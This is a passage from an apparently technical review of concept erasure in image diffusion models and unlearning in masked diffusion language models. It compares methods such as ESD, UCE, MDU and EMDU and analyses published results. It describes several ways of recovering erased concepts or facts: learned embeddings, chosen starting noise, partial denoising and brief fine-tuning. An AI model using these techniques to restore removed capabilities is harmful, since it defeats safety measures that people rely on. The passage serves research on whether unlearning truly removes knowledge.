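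The lack of a separate text encoder rules out AdvUnlearn's most successful version, which replaces only the encoder. It also complicates UCE. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works in any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, so it depends on cross-attention, which LLaDA lacks. LLaDA's key and value matrices process both prompt and response tokens, so an edit that changed how LLaDA processes a word in the prompt would also change how it processes that word in the response. UCE's least-squares formula could still be useful, since UCE generalises MEMIT, a method for editing facts in autoregressive language models.

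Diffusion transformers fall between the two designs. They keep the continuous noise and the separate text encoder, but after encoding, text and image tokens share many layers. SafeDIG's steering worked worst in FLUX.1's later layers, which are the most like LLaDA's because they process all tokens with the same weights. It worked best in the middle layers, which have separate weights for text and image tokens and combine the two only through attention.

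## How erased image concepts come back

Researchers mostly test how robust concept erasure is by searching for prompts that bring the concept back. But a concept that no known prompt can recover may still return in other ways. Its return doesn't prove that the model had kept it, because some recovery tests can cause the model to relearn the concept.

*LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a generated image as the product of the text input, the latent state (the noisy, compressed image the model is working on) and the model's weights. A recovery test can change any one of these.

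| Test | What changes | What success shows | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt or its embedding | The erased model can still generate the concept from some input | The new input may itself describe the concept |
| Latent state | The starting noise or a half-finished image | The erased model can still produce or complete the concept from some state | The state may already contain much of the image |
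| Weights | The model, through further training | A little training is enough to produce the concept | The training may teach the concept afresh |

Recovering an erased concept is weaker evidence that the model already knew it when the test can adjust more values, because those values can hold more information about the concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a word embedding has 768 values, the latent state has 16,384 and the denoising network has about 860 million weights. Recovery through the input is therefore usually better evidence than recovery by changing the weights.

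### Changing the input

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested seven erasure methods from 2023, including ESD and UCE. They froze each model's weights after erasure and used example images to search for a new word embedding that would make the model generate the erased concept.

The search worked to some extent against all seven methods. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.9% of images from ordinary prompts and 57.9% of images from the learned embeddings, compared with 77.9% for the original model. The rate rose from 0.2% to 60.1% for ESD and from 2.9% to 59.4% for UCE. For two celebrities, the average across methods rose from 8% to 66%. People's average rating of how well images matched an erased artist's style rose from 1.31 to 3.7 on a five-point scale.

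Recovery varied a lot between objects. After ESD, the learned embeddings restored churches to 87.4% but golf balls to only 28.6%. After another method, Forget-Me-Not, the search recovered neither churches nor English springers. But Pham and colleagues found that models that resisted recovery could also produce poor images for unrelated prompts.

They argue that the erasure methods act as input filters, which block a concept's name and related prompts but leave the model able to draw it. As evidence, they show that embeddings learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased also produce that style in the original model. The search apparently found another description of the style that works in both models, rather than just a quirk of the erased ones.

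The term "input filter" describes UCE almost literally, because UCE's edit amounts to altering the prompt's embeddings. It is more of an interpretation for ESD-u, which changes layers that don't receive the prompt directly.

Some newer methods resist this search much better but have a drawback. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. The methods included RECE, which repeatedly finds and removes embeddings that would regenerate the concept, and Task Vector, which trains a model to draw the concept more often and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the erased concepts, except in the last column.

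| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Completed after 5 steps | Completed after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
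| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The three methods that best resist learned embeddings are also the worst at drawing unrelated concepts. RECE does less damage to unrelated concepts, but learned embeddings recovered the concepts it erased 58.2% of the time. A search for adversarial prompts recovered them only 7.2% of the time, so RECE would have looked quite robust if that had been the only test.

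Lu and colleagues distinguish between avoidance, which steers the model away from a concept it can still generate, and destruction, which makes the model less able to generate the concept. They place ESD and UCE nearer to avoidance, and gradient ascent and Task Vector nearer to destruction.

Other researchers still edit only the text encoder, as the best version of AdvUnlearn does. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) introduces one such method, HiRM, and reports that it withstands adversarial prompts. But HiRM leaves the denoising network unchanged, so its resistance to these prompts is not evidence that the network has lost the concept.

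### Changing the latent state

An image model produces different images from different starting noise. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (*Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, 2024) looked for starting noise that would make a model reproduce existing images of a concept that had been erased from it. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, and found such noise in every case.

They also checked whether this noise was plausible, meaning similar to the noise that the model normally starts from. Let $D(E)$ be the distance between the likelihood scores of noise recovered from images of the erased concept and those of ordinary random noise, and let $D(R)$ be the same distance for unrelated images. Their measure is

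$$d=\frac{D(E)}{D(R)}$$

A value near 1 means the noise for the erased concept is about as plausible as the noise for anything else. Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate successful erasure with a value of about 43. The highest value they measured for whole concepts was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. Many erased models scored about the same as the original.

The erased models' ability to render these images is weak evidence that they still know the concept, because the starting noise has as many values as the compressed image and can carry much of the image itself. When Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a photograph of a church into small squares and shuffled them, a model with churches erased could still partly reproduce the result, which no model would have learned to draw. The reproduction was poor and its starting noise was less plausible than the noise for real images, so the test partly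 separates real images from scrambled ones. However, even plausible noise is very unlikely to come up by chance, because so many other noise samples are possible.

Lu and colleagues gave the erased models partly denoised images instead. The original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model completed the rest. STEREO resists this fairly well after 5 steps (3.2%) but much less well after 10 (21.2%). After 10 steps, the original model has supplied part of the picture, so the erased model may only be completing a shape it could not have produced on its own.

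Their added-noise test avoids this problem, and it is some of the best evidence that ESD leaves concepts in the model. The test adds random noise after each denoising step, so the model can produce a wider range of images from the same ordinary prompt. The noise contains no information about the concept, so any depiction of it has to come from the model's weights. The rate rose from 3.6% to 30.7% for ESD-x and from 1.0% to 27.7% for ESD-u. Keeping the best of several attempts accounts for some of the increase, but it can't produce a concept that the weights don't contain.

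More recent attacks use no text prompt. *VisualErase* describes TINA+, which recovers erased concepts through visual inversion, and argues that erasure must remove the visual route to a concept as well as the words that trigger it.

### Changing the weights

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, briefly trained erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 further, using two methods. The first runs for about 200 steps with ESD's training target reversed, which pulls the model towards the erased concept. The second runs for 500 steps with DreamBooth, a common way to teach an image model a new subject from a few pictures. On a single consumer graphics card, restoring cassette players took about six minutes with the reversed target and four with DreamBooth.

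They measured how often a classifier recognised each of the ten objects in the generated images. The table shows the rates for four objects and the average for all ten.

| Object | Original | After ESD | ESD, reversed target | ESD, DreamBooth | After UCE | UCE, reversed target | UCE, DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.5% | 2.5% | 99.3% | 81.0% |
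| Golf ball | 93.3% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 33.8% | 68.5% | 90.5% | 15.0% |
| Chain saw | 77.3% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 54.3% | 0.0% | 43.0% | 98.5% |
| Tench | 68.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 29.5% |
| Average of ten | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The reversed target returned accuracy to roughly its original level for every object that ESD had erased. After UCE, recovery varied much more. The French horn reached 99.3%, but the tench, a kind of fish, reached only 4.5%. UCE barely erased golf balls, and DreamBooth then reduced their accuracy from 68.5% to 15.0%. DreamBooth may have replaced the model's general concept of a golf ball with a narrower one based on the training pictures.

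Liu and Zhang used CLIP scores to measure how well five artists' styles came back. The reversed target raised ESD's average score from 0.093 to 0.217, almost the original 0.219. With DreamBooth, the average was 0.666, and Caravaggio's style scored 0.971. CLIP similarities between an image and a text rarely exceed about 0.4, so the DreamBooth scores probably measure something else, such as similarity to the training pictures.

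It is also unclear which model supplies the reversed target. The notation suggests the original model, but the discussion of the results refers to signals inside the erased one. Recovering the concept is strong evidence that it was still there if the target comes from the erased model, but if the target comes from the original, the erased model is relearning the concept from a model that never lost it.

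Sun and colleagues suggest that erasure leaves the latent space largely intact but blocks the usual path from a concept's name to its images. In their account, prompt attacks bypass the blocked path, while their method, LURE, reopens it. Although LURE's name refers to latent space, the method trains the denoising network, so it tests recovery by changing the model's weights.

LURE trains an erased model for 1,000 steps on three images per concept, with a penalty that reduces interference between concepts. After UCE had erased four objects at once, LURE raised average accuracy on them from about 0% to 97%, matching the original model. It raised accuracy from 0% to 87% after RECE, and from 11% to 99% after SPEED, a method designed to confine its edits to directions that don't affect other concepts.

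The theory behind LURE doesn't show that the path from a concept's name to its images survived erasure. Sun and colleagues use the implicit function theorem to argue that some small change to the weights restores the match between the name and the images. But even if erasure had removed the concept completely, some change would restore the match, because one could put the original weights back.

LURE also uses a separate classifier during image generation. The classifier, trained on real images of the concepts, checks the latent state and rejects attempts that don't match. In a test with three erased objects, removing this check lowered accuracy on tench from 69.6% to 36.2%. Plain fine-tuning on all three objects together reached only 13.2% accuracy on tench and 9.6% on English springers, so these concepts didn't return as soon as training resumed. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor result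 to conflicts between the updates for different concepts.

### Return after unrelated fine-tuning

Erased concepts can also come back when nobody is trying to recover them. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts with seven methods and then fine-tuned the models on other concepts of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on pictures of different celebrities. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the erased concepts before and after this fine-tuning.

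| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The celebrity results are better evidence of retained knowledge than the targeted tests. A model can't learn what a particular celebrity looks like from pictures of other people, so the likeness must have remained in the weights.

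Erased concepts can return after very little training. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, some of their likenesses began to return after 20 training steps. Erased concepts can also appear when a user asks for something else. For example, one fine-tuned model drew a car when asked for an aeroplane.

Concepts erased with UCE hardly returned after ordinary fine-tuning, although learned embeddings and targeted fine-tuning both recover them. An erasure method can therefore withstand ordinary fine-tuning without removing the concept from the model. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is stable because its edit maps the concept directly to a more general one and changes only the cross-attention layers.

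They also analyse a simplified, linear diffusion model, in which training pushes on the erased directions with a strength of at least

$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise at step $t$, and $\gamma$ measures how much the fine-tuning directions overlap with the erased ones. The paper concludes that erased concepts return because of this overlap.

In their linear model, however, the push doesn't depend on the overlap. If erasure was complete, the push's strength is exactly $2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ times the square root of the number of erased dimensions, whatever the training images show, because the model has to learn to remove random noise in every direction. The analysis explains why training changes the erased parts of the model again, but not why a particular person's face comes back.

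In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) designed SHACE, an erasure method meant to survive this kind of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the original model on unrelated concepts and looked for attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) whose outputs hardly changed. When models with an erased concept were fine-tuned, the outputs of these stable heads ended up closer to the original model's than those of other heads did. They infer that fine-tuning tends to undo any erasure stored in these heads, so SHACE changes only other parts of the network.

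Li and colleagues report that SHACE resists the recovery of erased concepts better across several fine-tuning methods while preserving image quality. Their explanation is less certain, because the stable heads might also end up closer to the original if erasure had changed them less. They note that ResAlign, an earlier method that accounts for later fine-tuning during erasure, depends on which kinds of fine-tuning it accounts for. SHACE has a similar dependence, since it uses three common fine-tuning methods to choose its stable heads. It is also designed to withstand training on unrelated concepts, not deliberate training on images of the erased concept.

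### Recovery or fresh learning?

Fine-tuning on examples can teach an image model a concept that was absent from its training data. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about nine million photographs, after filtering out nearly all paintings and drawings. They then taught it the styles of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings for each. Participants preferred its rendering of a style to that of Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name, 76.2% of the time.

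If DreamBooth restores an erased artist's style, that alone is weak evidence that the model had kept it. A fair test compares the erased model with one that was never trained on the concept. If both receive the same training and the erased model learns the concept faster, it probably kept something useful.

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) trained image models to forget a class of images, such as one digit, and then measured how quickly the models relearned it compared with a control model trained from scratch without that class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the unlearned model relearned the class more slowly than the control. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it relearned faster, so the forgetting there was incomplete.

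The MNIST result is consistent with real forgetting, but a model that had simply lost the digit should learn it about as fast as the control. Slower learning may mean that unlearning left an obstacle or damaged the model in some other way. Mandal and Gottwald don't report the same comparison for their ImageNet diffusion transformer, which is closer to the models in the erasure studies.

The other studies deal with fresh learning to different degrees:

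| Study | Information about the concept that the test adds | Control for fresh learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Example images, compressed into a word embedding | Partial: concepts that were rare or absent in training |
| Rusanovsky and colleagues | The whole target image | Partial: a scrambled image |
| Lu and colleagues, added noise | None | Not needed |
| Liu and Zhang | Example images, or a reversed training target | None reported |
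| Sun and colleagues | Three images per concept | None reported |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | None, only images of other concepts | Not needed for celebrities |
| Mandal and Gottwald | Images of the forgotten class | A model that never saw the class |

In the first part of Pham and colleagues' control, learned embeddings in Stable Diffusion worked much worse for two film characters who were rare or absent in the training data than for two who were common. For the second part, they trained two small models on MNIST, one of them without the digit 0, and the search worked worse on the model trained without it. They show example images for both comparisons but no success rates. Still, the results fit the idea that a word embedding mostly gives access to what the model has already learned.

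Proper controls are rare, and one reason is the compute they require. According to Ren and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 took about 150,000 hours to train on A100 chips, and few research groups could train it again without a particular concept. Ren and colleagues' own model took about 11,400 hours and could serve as an approximate control for artists' styles. Researchers could teach Van Gogh's style to this model and to a version of Stable Diffusion from which the style had been erased, then compare how fast each one learns it. The two models differ in their training data and text encoders, so only a large difference in speed would mean much.

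### Predictions for text diffusion

The image results suggest that unlearning in a masked diffusion model will often hide knowledge without removing it. They also suggest that a method can pass one recovery test and fail another, as UCE does.

The closest text equivalent of a half-finished image is a partly filled response. If text models behave similarly, LLaDA might fail to produce an unlearned fact from a fully masked response but produce it when some of the surrounding words are already filled in. Fine-tuning on unrelated data might also bring facts back, particularly if they were removed by gradual training, as in ESD and EraseDiff for images, rather than by a one-off edit, as in UCE.

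Masked diffusion language models may behave differently, however. ESD trains on a concept's name, whereas unlearning in a masked diffusion model can train on many partly masked versions of the forgotten text. This might block some of the ways that erased concepts return in image models. An edit to LLaDA also can't act on the prompt alone, as UCE's edit does. And generation starts from a fully masked response, which is always the same, so there is no starting noise to search through.

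The return of an erased fact would also mean something different from the return of an erased style. A model can rebuild a painting style from colours and textures it learned elsewhere, but it can't work out an arbitrary date or telephone number that way. If such a fact returned after training on text that didn't contain it, the model would almost certainly have kept it. But a single sentence can teach the model the fact again, and a partly filled response can reveal most of the answer.

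A proper control takes much less compute with text. Researchers could train a model on invented facts and then try to make it unlearn them. They could then compare how quickly it relearns the facts with how quickly the original model, which never saw them, learns them. This would avoid training another large model from scratch.

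## Unlearning in masked diffusion language models

Invented facts make unlearning easier to study, because a model can't have learned them anywhere else. The TOFU benchmark therefore uses questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Lee and colleagues (a different team from the one behind adaptive steering) used TOFU to test the first published unlearning method for masked diffusion models. Garber and Tirer used it to test an improved version of that method.

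The improved version nearly eliminates the answers the model was meant to forget and leaves most others intact. But it removes the targeted answers mainly by making the model return an empty response, and neither team tried to restore the facts with further training.

### Undoing the effect of the question

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU). A masked diffusion model can predict the missing words of an answer with the question visible or with mask symbols in its place. MDU compares these two predictions, as classifier-free guidance does. Fine-tuning on a question and its answer moves the prediction made with the question visible away from the one made with it masked, and MDU moves it back toward the masked one.

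For a question $x$ with answer $y$, the procedure masks a random part of the answer to get $y_t$. The model being trained, $\theta$, predicts the masked tokens with the question visible. A frozen copy of the original model, $\theta_0$, predicts them with the question replaced by masks, written $m$. The loss is the average KL divergence between the two over the masked positions $M_t$:

$$\frac{1}{|M_t|}\sum_{i\in M_t}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_t)\,\Big\Vert\,\tfrac{1}{Z_i}\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid m,y_t)^{\tau}\right)$$

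$Z_i$ rescales the target so that its probabilities sum to 1. If the benchmark provides a retain set, MDU adds the ordinary training loss on it.

The temperature $\tau$, between 0 and 1, controls how flat the target is. Suppose the frozen copy gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With $\tau=1$ the target keeps those values, with $\tau=0.5$ it becomes about 0.67 and 0.33, and with $\tau=0$ both words get 0.5. In a real model, $\tau=0$ makes the target uniform over the whole vocabulary. Lee and colleagues describe low temperatures as better for forgetting and high ones as better for preserving everything else.

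The MDU paper cites Erased Stable Diffusion as a precedent for removing a prompt's effect. MDU with $\tau=1$ corresponds to $\eta=0$ in Erased Stable Diffusion, because it stops at the unprompted prediction instead of moving past it.

Lee and colleagues also describe MDU as guidance towards a mixture of the two predictions, proportional to

$$p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_t)^{1-\tau}\;p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid m,y_t)^{\tau}$$

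This matches the loss only at $\tau=1$. At $\tau=0$, the mixture is the model's current prediction, so nothing would change, but the loss pushes the model towards uniform guessing. The temperature therefore doesn't work like a guidance strength.

Garber and Tirer, by contrast, write that image erasure methods don't directly transfer to masked text because those methods depend on Gaussian noise over continuous values. But their own method relies on comparing prompted and unprompted predictions, which they call the discrete analogue of the split in classifier-free guidance.

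### Adapting the older objectives

Lee and colleagues compared MDU with six methods designed for autoregressive models. To adapt them, they mostly replaced the negative log-likelihood of an answer with the masked diffusion loss on that answer, $\mathcal L$. Gradient ascent then increases $\mathcal L$ on the forget set without limit. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as the model forgets, by comparing $\mathcal L$ with its value under a frozen reference model:

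$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\mathcal L_\theta-\mathcal L_{\text{ref}}]\big)$$

At the start, the two losses are equal, so NPO gives the gradient the same weight as gradient ascent does. With $\beta=0.2$, the value used in these tests, that weight falls to about 24% of its initial value once the loss has risen by 10.

SimNPO drops the reference model and divides the loss by the answer's length. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) gives the most weight to the tokens the model predicts most confidently. The other two are gradient difference and direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer a made-up answer to the real one.

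### What the first method achieved

Both teams used the TOFU setting where a model must forget 20 of the 200 authors. They fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on all 200, with 1,000 passes through the data for LLaDA and 300 for Dream. They then unlearned the 20 and asked the models questions about the forgotten authors, the retained ones, real authors and general world facts.

ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer. The second score, answer probability, comes from hiding random parts of the reference answer 128 times and measuring how well the model predicts the hidden tokens from the rest. These are the results that Lee and colleagues report:

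| Method | LLaDA, forget ROUGE-L | LLaDA, retain ROUGE-L | LLaDA, forget probability | Dream, forget ROUGE-L | Dream, retain ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.380 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.348 | 0.361 | 0.020 | 0.456 | 0.487 |
| NPO | 0.372 | 0.726 | 0.009 | 0.361 | 0.742 |
| SimNPO | 0.485 | 0.804 | 0.036 | 0.297 | 0.853 |
| WGA | 0.122 | 0.696 | 0.010 | 0.370 | 0.821 |
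| MDU, $\tau=0$ | 0.069 | 0.868 | 0.000 | 0.191 | 0.904 |
| MDU, $\tau=0.5$ | 0.098 | 0.853 | 0.001 | 0.158 | 0.931 |
| MDU, $\tau=1$ | 0.034 | 0.511 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.903 |

On these figures, MDU beats every older method on both models. But LLaDA's ROUGE-L scores contradict the stated role of the temperature, since the model forgets the most and preserves the least at $\tau=1$. The answer probabilities do fit that role. Between $\tau=0$ and $\tau=1$, the probability of answers the model should forget rises from 0.000 to 0.074, and that of answers it should retain rises from 0.381 to 0.485.

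The temperature also changes what the model writes instead of the forgotten answer. The output is garbled or empty at $\tau=0$ but can be fluent and wrong at $\tau=1$. For example, when asked for the birth date of a fictional author born on 9 June 1951, LLaDA answered 26 October 1951, which still has the correct year.

Such answers can't be typical, however. That sentence shares six of its eight words with the reference and would score about 0.75 on ROUGE-L. Since LLaDA's average is 0.034, at most about 5% of its answers can score that high. Most must have been empty, garbled or worded very differently, and the low average doesn't show which.

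The second benchmark, RWKU, tests whether models can forget real public figures they learned about in pre-training. Lee and colleagues unlearned ten people, one at a time, with no retain set. On fill-in-the-blank questions about the forgotten person, LLaDA's score fell from 0.488 to 0.015 with MDU at $\tau=0$ and to 0.085 with NPO. On the same kind of question about related people, which the model should still answer, it fell from 0.551 to 0.330 with MDU and to 0.252 with NPO. Raising $\tau$ to 1 brought MDU's score on related people up to 0.431 but left more knowledge of the forgotten person, with a score of 0.108.

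### Two faults in the method

In October 2026, Garber and Tirer identified two faults in MDU and proposed a corrected version, Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning (EMDU).

The first fault is that the target can contain the fact the model is supposed to forget. The frozen copy's input leaves out the question but includes any part of the answer that the random masking leaves visible. One TOFU answer reads "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa." In Garber and Tirer's illustration, the full name is still visible with half of the answer masked, and "Yun-Hwa" with three-quarters masked. A model that has memorised the name could then predict "Hsiao" without the question.

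This happens often. Drawing the masking level uniformly makes a four-token name equally likely to have zero, one, two, three or four tokens masked, so the whole name is hidden only one time in five.

The problem also shows up in one of Lee and colleagues' examples. When the question was hidden but the author's name and "Thrawn saga" were visible, the frozen copy generated the fact the model was meant to forget, that the author was working on a novel continuing the saga.

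EMDU masks the frozen copy's whole answer. The model being trained still sees a partly masked one.

The second fault concerns the direction of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. Let $q$ be the model's prediction, $p$ the target and $z_j$ the logit of token $j$, meaning its score before conversion into a probability. The gradients in the two directions are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)}{\partial z_j}=q_j\Big(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j}-\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)}{\partial z_j}=q_j-p_j$$

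MDU uses the first and EMDU the second. Suppose there are only two tokens, the model has memorised the first so that $q=(0.99,0.01)$, and the target is $p=(0.5,0.5)$. The divergence in MDU's direction is

$$0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.5}\approx0.637$$

Since $\log(0.99/0.5)\approx0.683$, the gradient for the first logit is about $0.99\times(0.683-0.637)\approx0.045$. In EMDU's direction it is $0.99-0.5=0.49$, about eleven times as large. When the model is more certain, with $q=(0.999,0.001)$, MDU's gradient falls to about 0.007 and EMDU's rises to 0.499. So MDU's gradient is weakest for the tokens that the model has memorised best.

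Both losses are minimised when $q=p$, so they differ only in how training gets there. For a uniform target over LLaDA's 126,464 tokens, MDU's direction pushes harder than EMDU's when the memorised token's probability is below about 0.93, and is increasingly weaker above that.

Most of the forgotten answers were above that level. After fine-tuning on TOFU, LLaDA gave the correct token a probability above 0.99 at 77.2% of the answer positions that Garber and Tirer checked. Nine passes of unlearning with the divergence in MDU's direction lowered this share to 18.8%, and the decline had almost stopped by the sixth pass. Reversing the divergence and leaving everything else unchanged lowered it to 0.9%.

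Even with the reversed divergence, the average probability of the correct token levelled off at 0.37. Both runs still used the partly visible answer for the target, and this leak may explain much of the remaining probability.

Lee and colleagues' measurements fit the same account. They compared LLaDA's predictions with and without the question and found that, for tokens that depend on stored knowledge, MDU reduced the difference by only about 21%.

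Correcting one fault at a time shows that both matter:

| Version | LLaDA, forget | LLaDA, retain | Dream, forget | Dream, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDU, re-run | 0.113 | 0.467 | 0.258 | 0.394 |
| Divergence reversed | 0.031 | 0.644 | 0.000 | 0.512 |
| Frozen copy's answer fully masked | 0.032 | 0.409 | 0.000 | 0.636 |
| Both changes (EMDU) | 0.030 | 0.802 | 0.000 | 0.855 |

Either change alone is enough for strong forgetting on these ROUGE-L scores. Combining them preserves far more of what the model should remember.

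### Empty answers

After unlearning with EMDU, LLaDA gives empty answers to 71.8% of the questions about forgotten authors, and Dream gives empty answers to 99.0%. For other questions, at most 0.5% of answers are empty. This is probably because the frozen copy has no content to predict when both question and answer are hidden, so it favours end-of-text tokens.

The result resembles that of A2D, which trains a model to predict end-of-text tokens instead of a harmful answer. But training the model directly on an empty answer worked much worse here, with a forget score of 0.137 and a retain score of 0.513 on LLaDA.

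Garber and Tirer argue that an empty answer is safer than garbled text, which can contain fragments of the fact, or a fluent falsehood, which a user can't recognise as false. This is a good argument about what a deployed system should output, but an empty answer is little evidence that the knowledge is gone, because it scores zero on ROUGE-L whether the model has lost the fact or only learned to output nothing.

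When the questions were reworded, LLaDA's ROUGE-L score rose only from 0.030 to 0.090, and Dream's from 0.000 to 0.008, so the forgetting doesn't depend on the exact wording.

The answer probability is more informative because it can be measured even when the model outputs no answer. Under EMDU it fell from 0.337 to 0.008 on LLaDA and from 0.837 to 0.001 on Dream. But this score behaves like a geometric mean, so a few very low values can dominate it. If a model gave half of the hidden tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.0001, it would score about 0.0095, even though half of the answer would still be easy to recover.

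Scores this low may also indicate suppression, because a model that had never learned about an author could still predict ordinary words such as "was born in" from the surrounding answer. Garber and Tirer do not report comparing EMDU with a copy of LLaDA fine-tuned on only the other 180 authors, which would show whether EMDU's predictions look like those of a model that never learned the facts.

### Why the two papers disagree

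The teams used the same benchmark, models and older methods, but their results differ greatly. The table gives ROUGE-L for the forgotten and retained authors.

| Model | Method | Lee and colleagues: forget, retain | Garber and Tirer: forget, retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | NPO | 0.372, 0.726 | 0.231, 0.622 |
| LLaDA | SimNPO | 0.485, 0.804 | 0.151, 0.615 |
| LLaDA | MDU, $\tau=1$ | 0.034, 0.511 | 0.113, 0.467 |
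| LLaDA | EMDU | – | 0.030, 0.802 |
| Dream | NPO | 0.361, 0.742 | 0.039, 0.797 |
| Dream | SimNPO | 0.297, 0.853 | 0.016, 0.786 |
| Dream | MDU, $\tau=1$ | 0.199, 0.903 | 0.258, 0.394 |
| Dream | EMDU | – | 0.000, 0.855 |

The two sets of results are fairly close for MDU on LLaDA at $\tau=1$. They differ most on Dream, where MDU's retain score drops from 0.903 to 0.394 in the re-run and NPO improves greatly. In Garber and Tirer's tests on Dream, NPO, SimNPO and WGA all score better than MDU on both forgetting and retention. An objective designed for autoregressive models can therefore outperform one designed for diffusion when it uses the diffusion loss.

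Tuning probably explains much of this. Garber and Tirer searched over learning rates and training lengths for every method, whereas Lee and colleagues give neither for the unlearning stage. They also didn't release their trained models, and Garber and Tirer found several problems in the released code:

- It shuffled forget and retain examples together instead of using both in every update.
- By default, it took its retain examples from a file that TOFU reserves for evaluation, so training could have fitted the test.
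- It computed a different version of ROUGE-L from the one described in the paper.

One scoring problem is that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the code reads only the first character of the model's reply. LLaDA often begins its reply with "Answer: C", which the code counts as a choice of A. Moving "Answer:" to its official place in the prompt raised the original LLaDA's score from 0.400 to 0.680. Lee and colleagues report 0.395, close to the score before this change.

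The re-run doesn't show that EMDU is better in every respect. Lee and colleagues' best result on LLaDA, at $\tau=0$, has a higher retain score than EMDU (0.868 against 0.802). Garber and Tirer tried other temperatures for MDU and found none that beat EMDU, but they didn't retune the learning rate for each one. They also chose every method's settings by the gap between its forget and retain scores, so the reported scores may be somewhat optimistic. EMDU's results were stable over three runs, while the other methods were run once each.

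EMDU's advantage is also smaller on RWKU, where there is no retain set to protect other knowledge. These are Garber and Tirer's results:

| Model | Method | Forgotten person, fill in the blank | Forgotten person, adversarial questions | Related people, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | None | 0.484 | 0.475 | 0.344 |
| LLaDA | NPO | 0.160 | 0.270 | 0.241 |
| LLaDA | MDU | 0.320 | 0.179 | 0.235 |
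| LLaDA | EMDU | 0.120 | 0.141 | 0.242 |
| Dream | None | 0.425 | 0.460 | 0.361 |
| Dream | NPO | 0.136 | 0.237 | 0.310 |
| Dream | MDU | 0.266 | 0.123 | 0.064 |
| Dream | EMDU | 0.104 | 0.149 | 0.152 |

On Dream, EMDU removes more of the targeted knowledge than NPO, but it lowers the score on questions about related people by more than half, while NPO lowers it by about a seventh. EMDU also lowers Dream's score on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, from 0.366 to 0.280, while NPO does not lower it.

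### Response length, steps and surrounding text

A model can forget an answer under one sampler setting and produce it under another. In the ICML paper *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Diffusion Large Language Model Unlearning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning in diffusion models is highly sensitive to these settings. Garber and Tirer name response length and the number of denoising steps as the main ones, and retested their models at the six combinations used in that study. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for MDU and EMDU at four of these combinations, for the forgotten authors and, on Dream only, for real authors.

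| Length, steps | LLaDA forget, MDU | LLaDA forget, EMDU | Dream forget, MDU | Dream real authors, MDU | Dream real authors, EMDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 32 | 0.171 | 0.037 | 0.210 | 0.390 | 0.583 |
| 64, 32 | 0.166 | 0.025 | 0.266 | 0.222 | 0.546 |
| 128, 32 | 0.113 | 0.030 | 0.218 | 0.081 | 0.480 |
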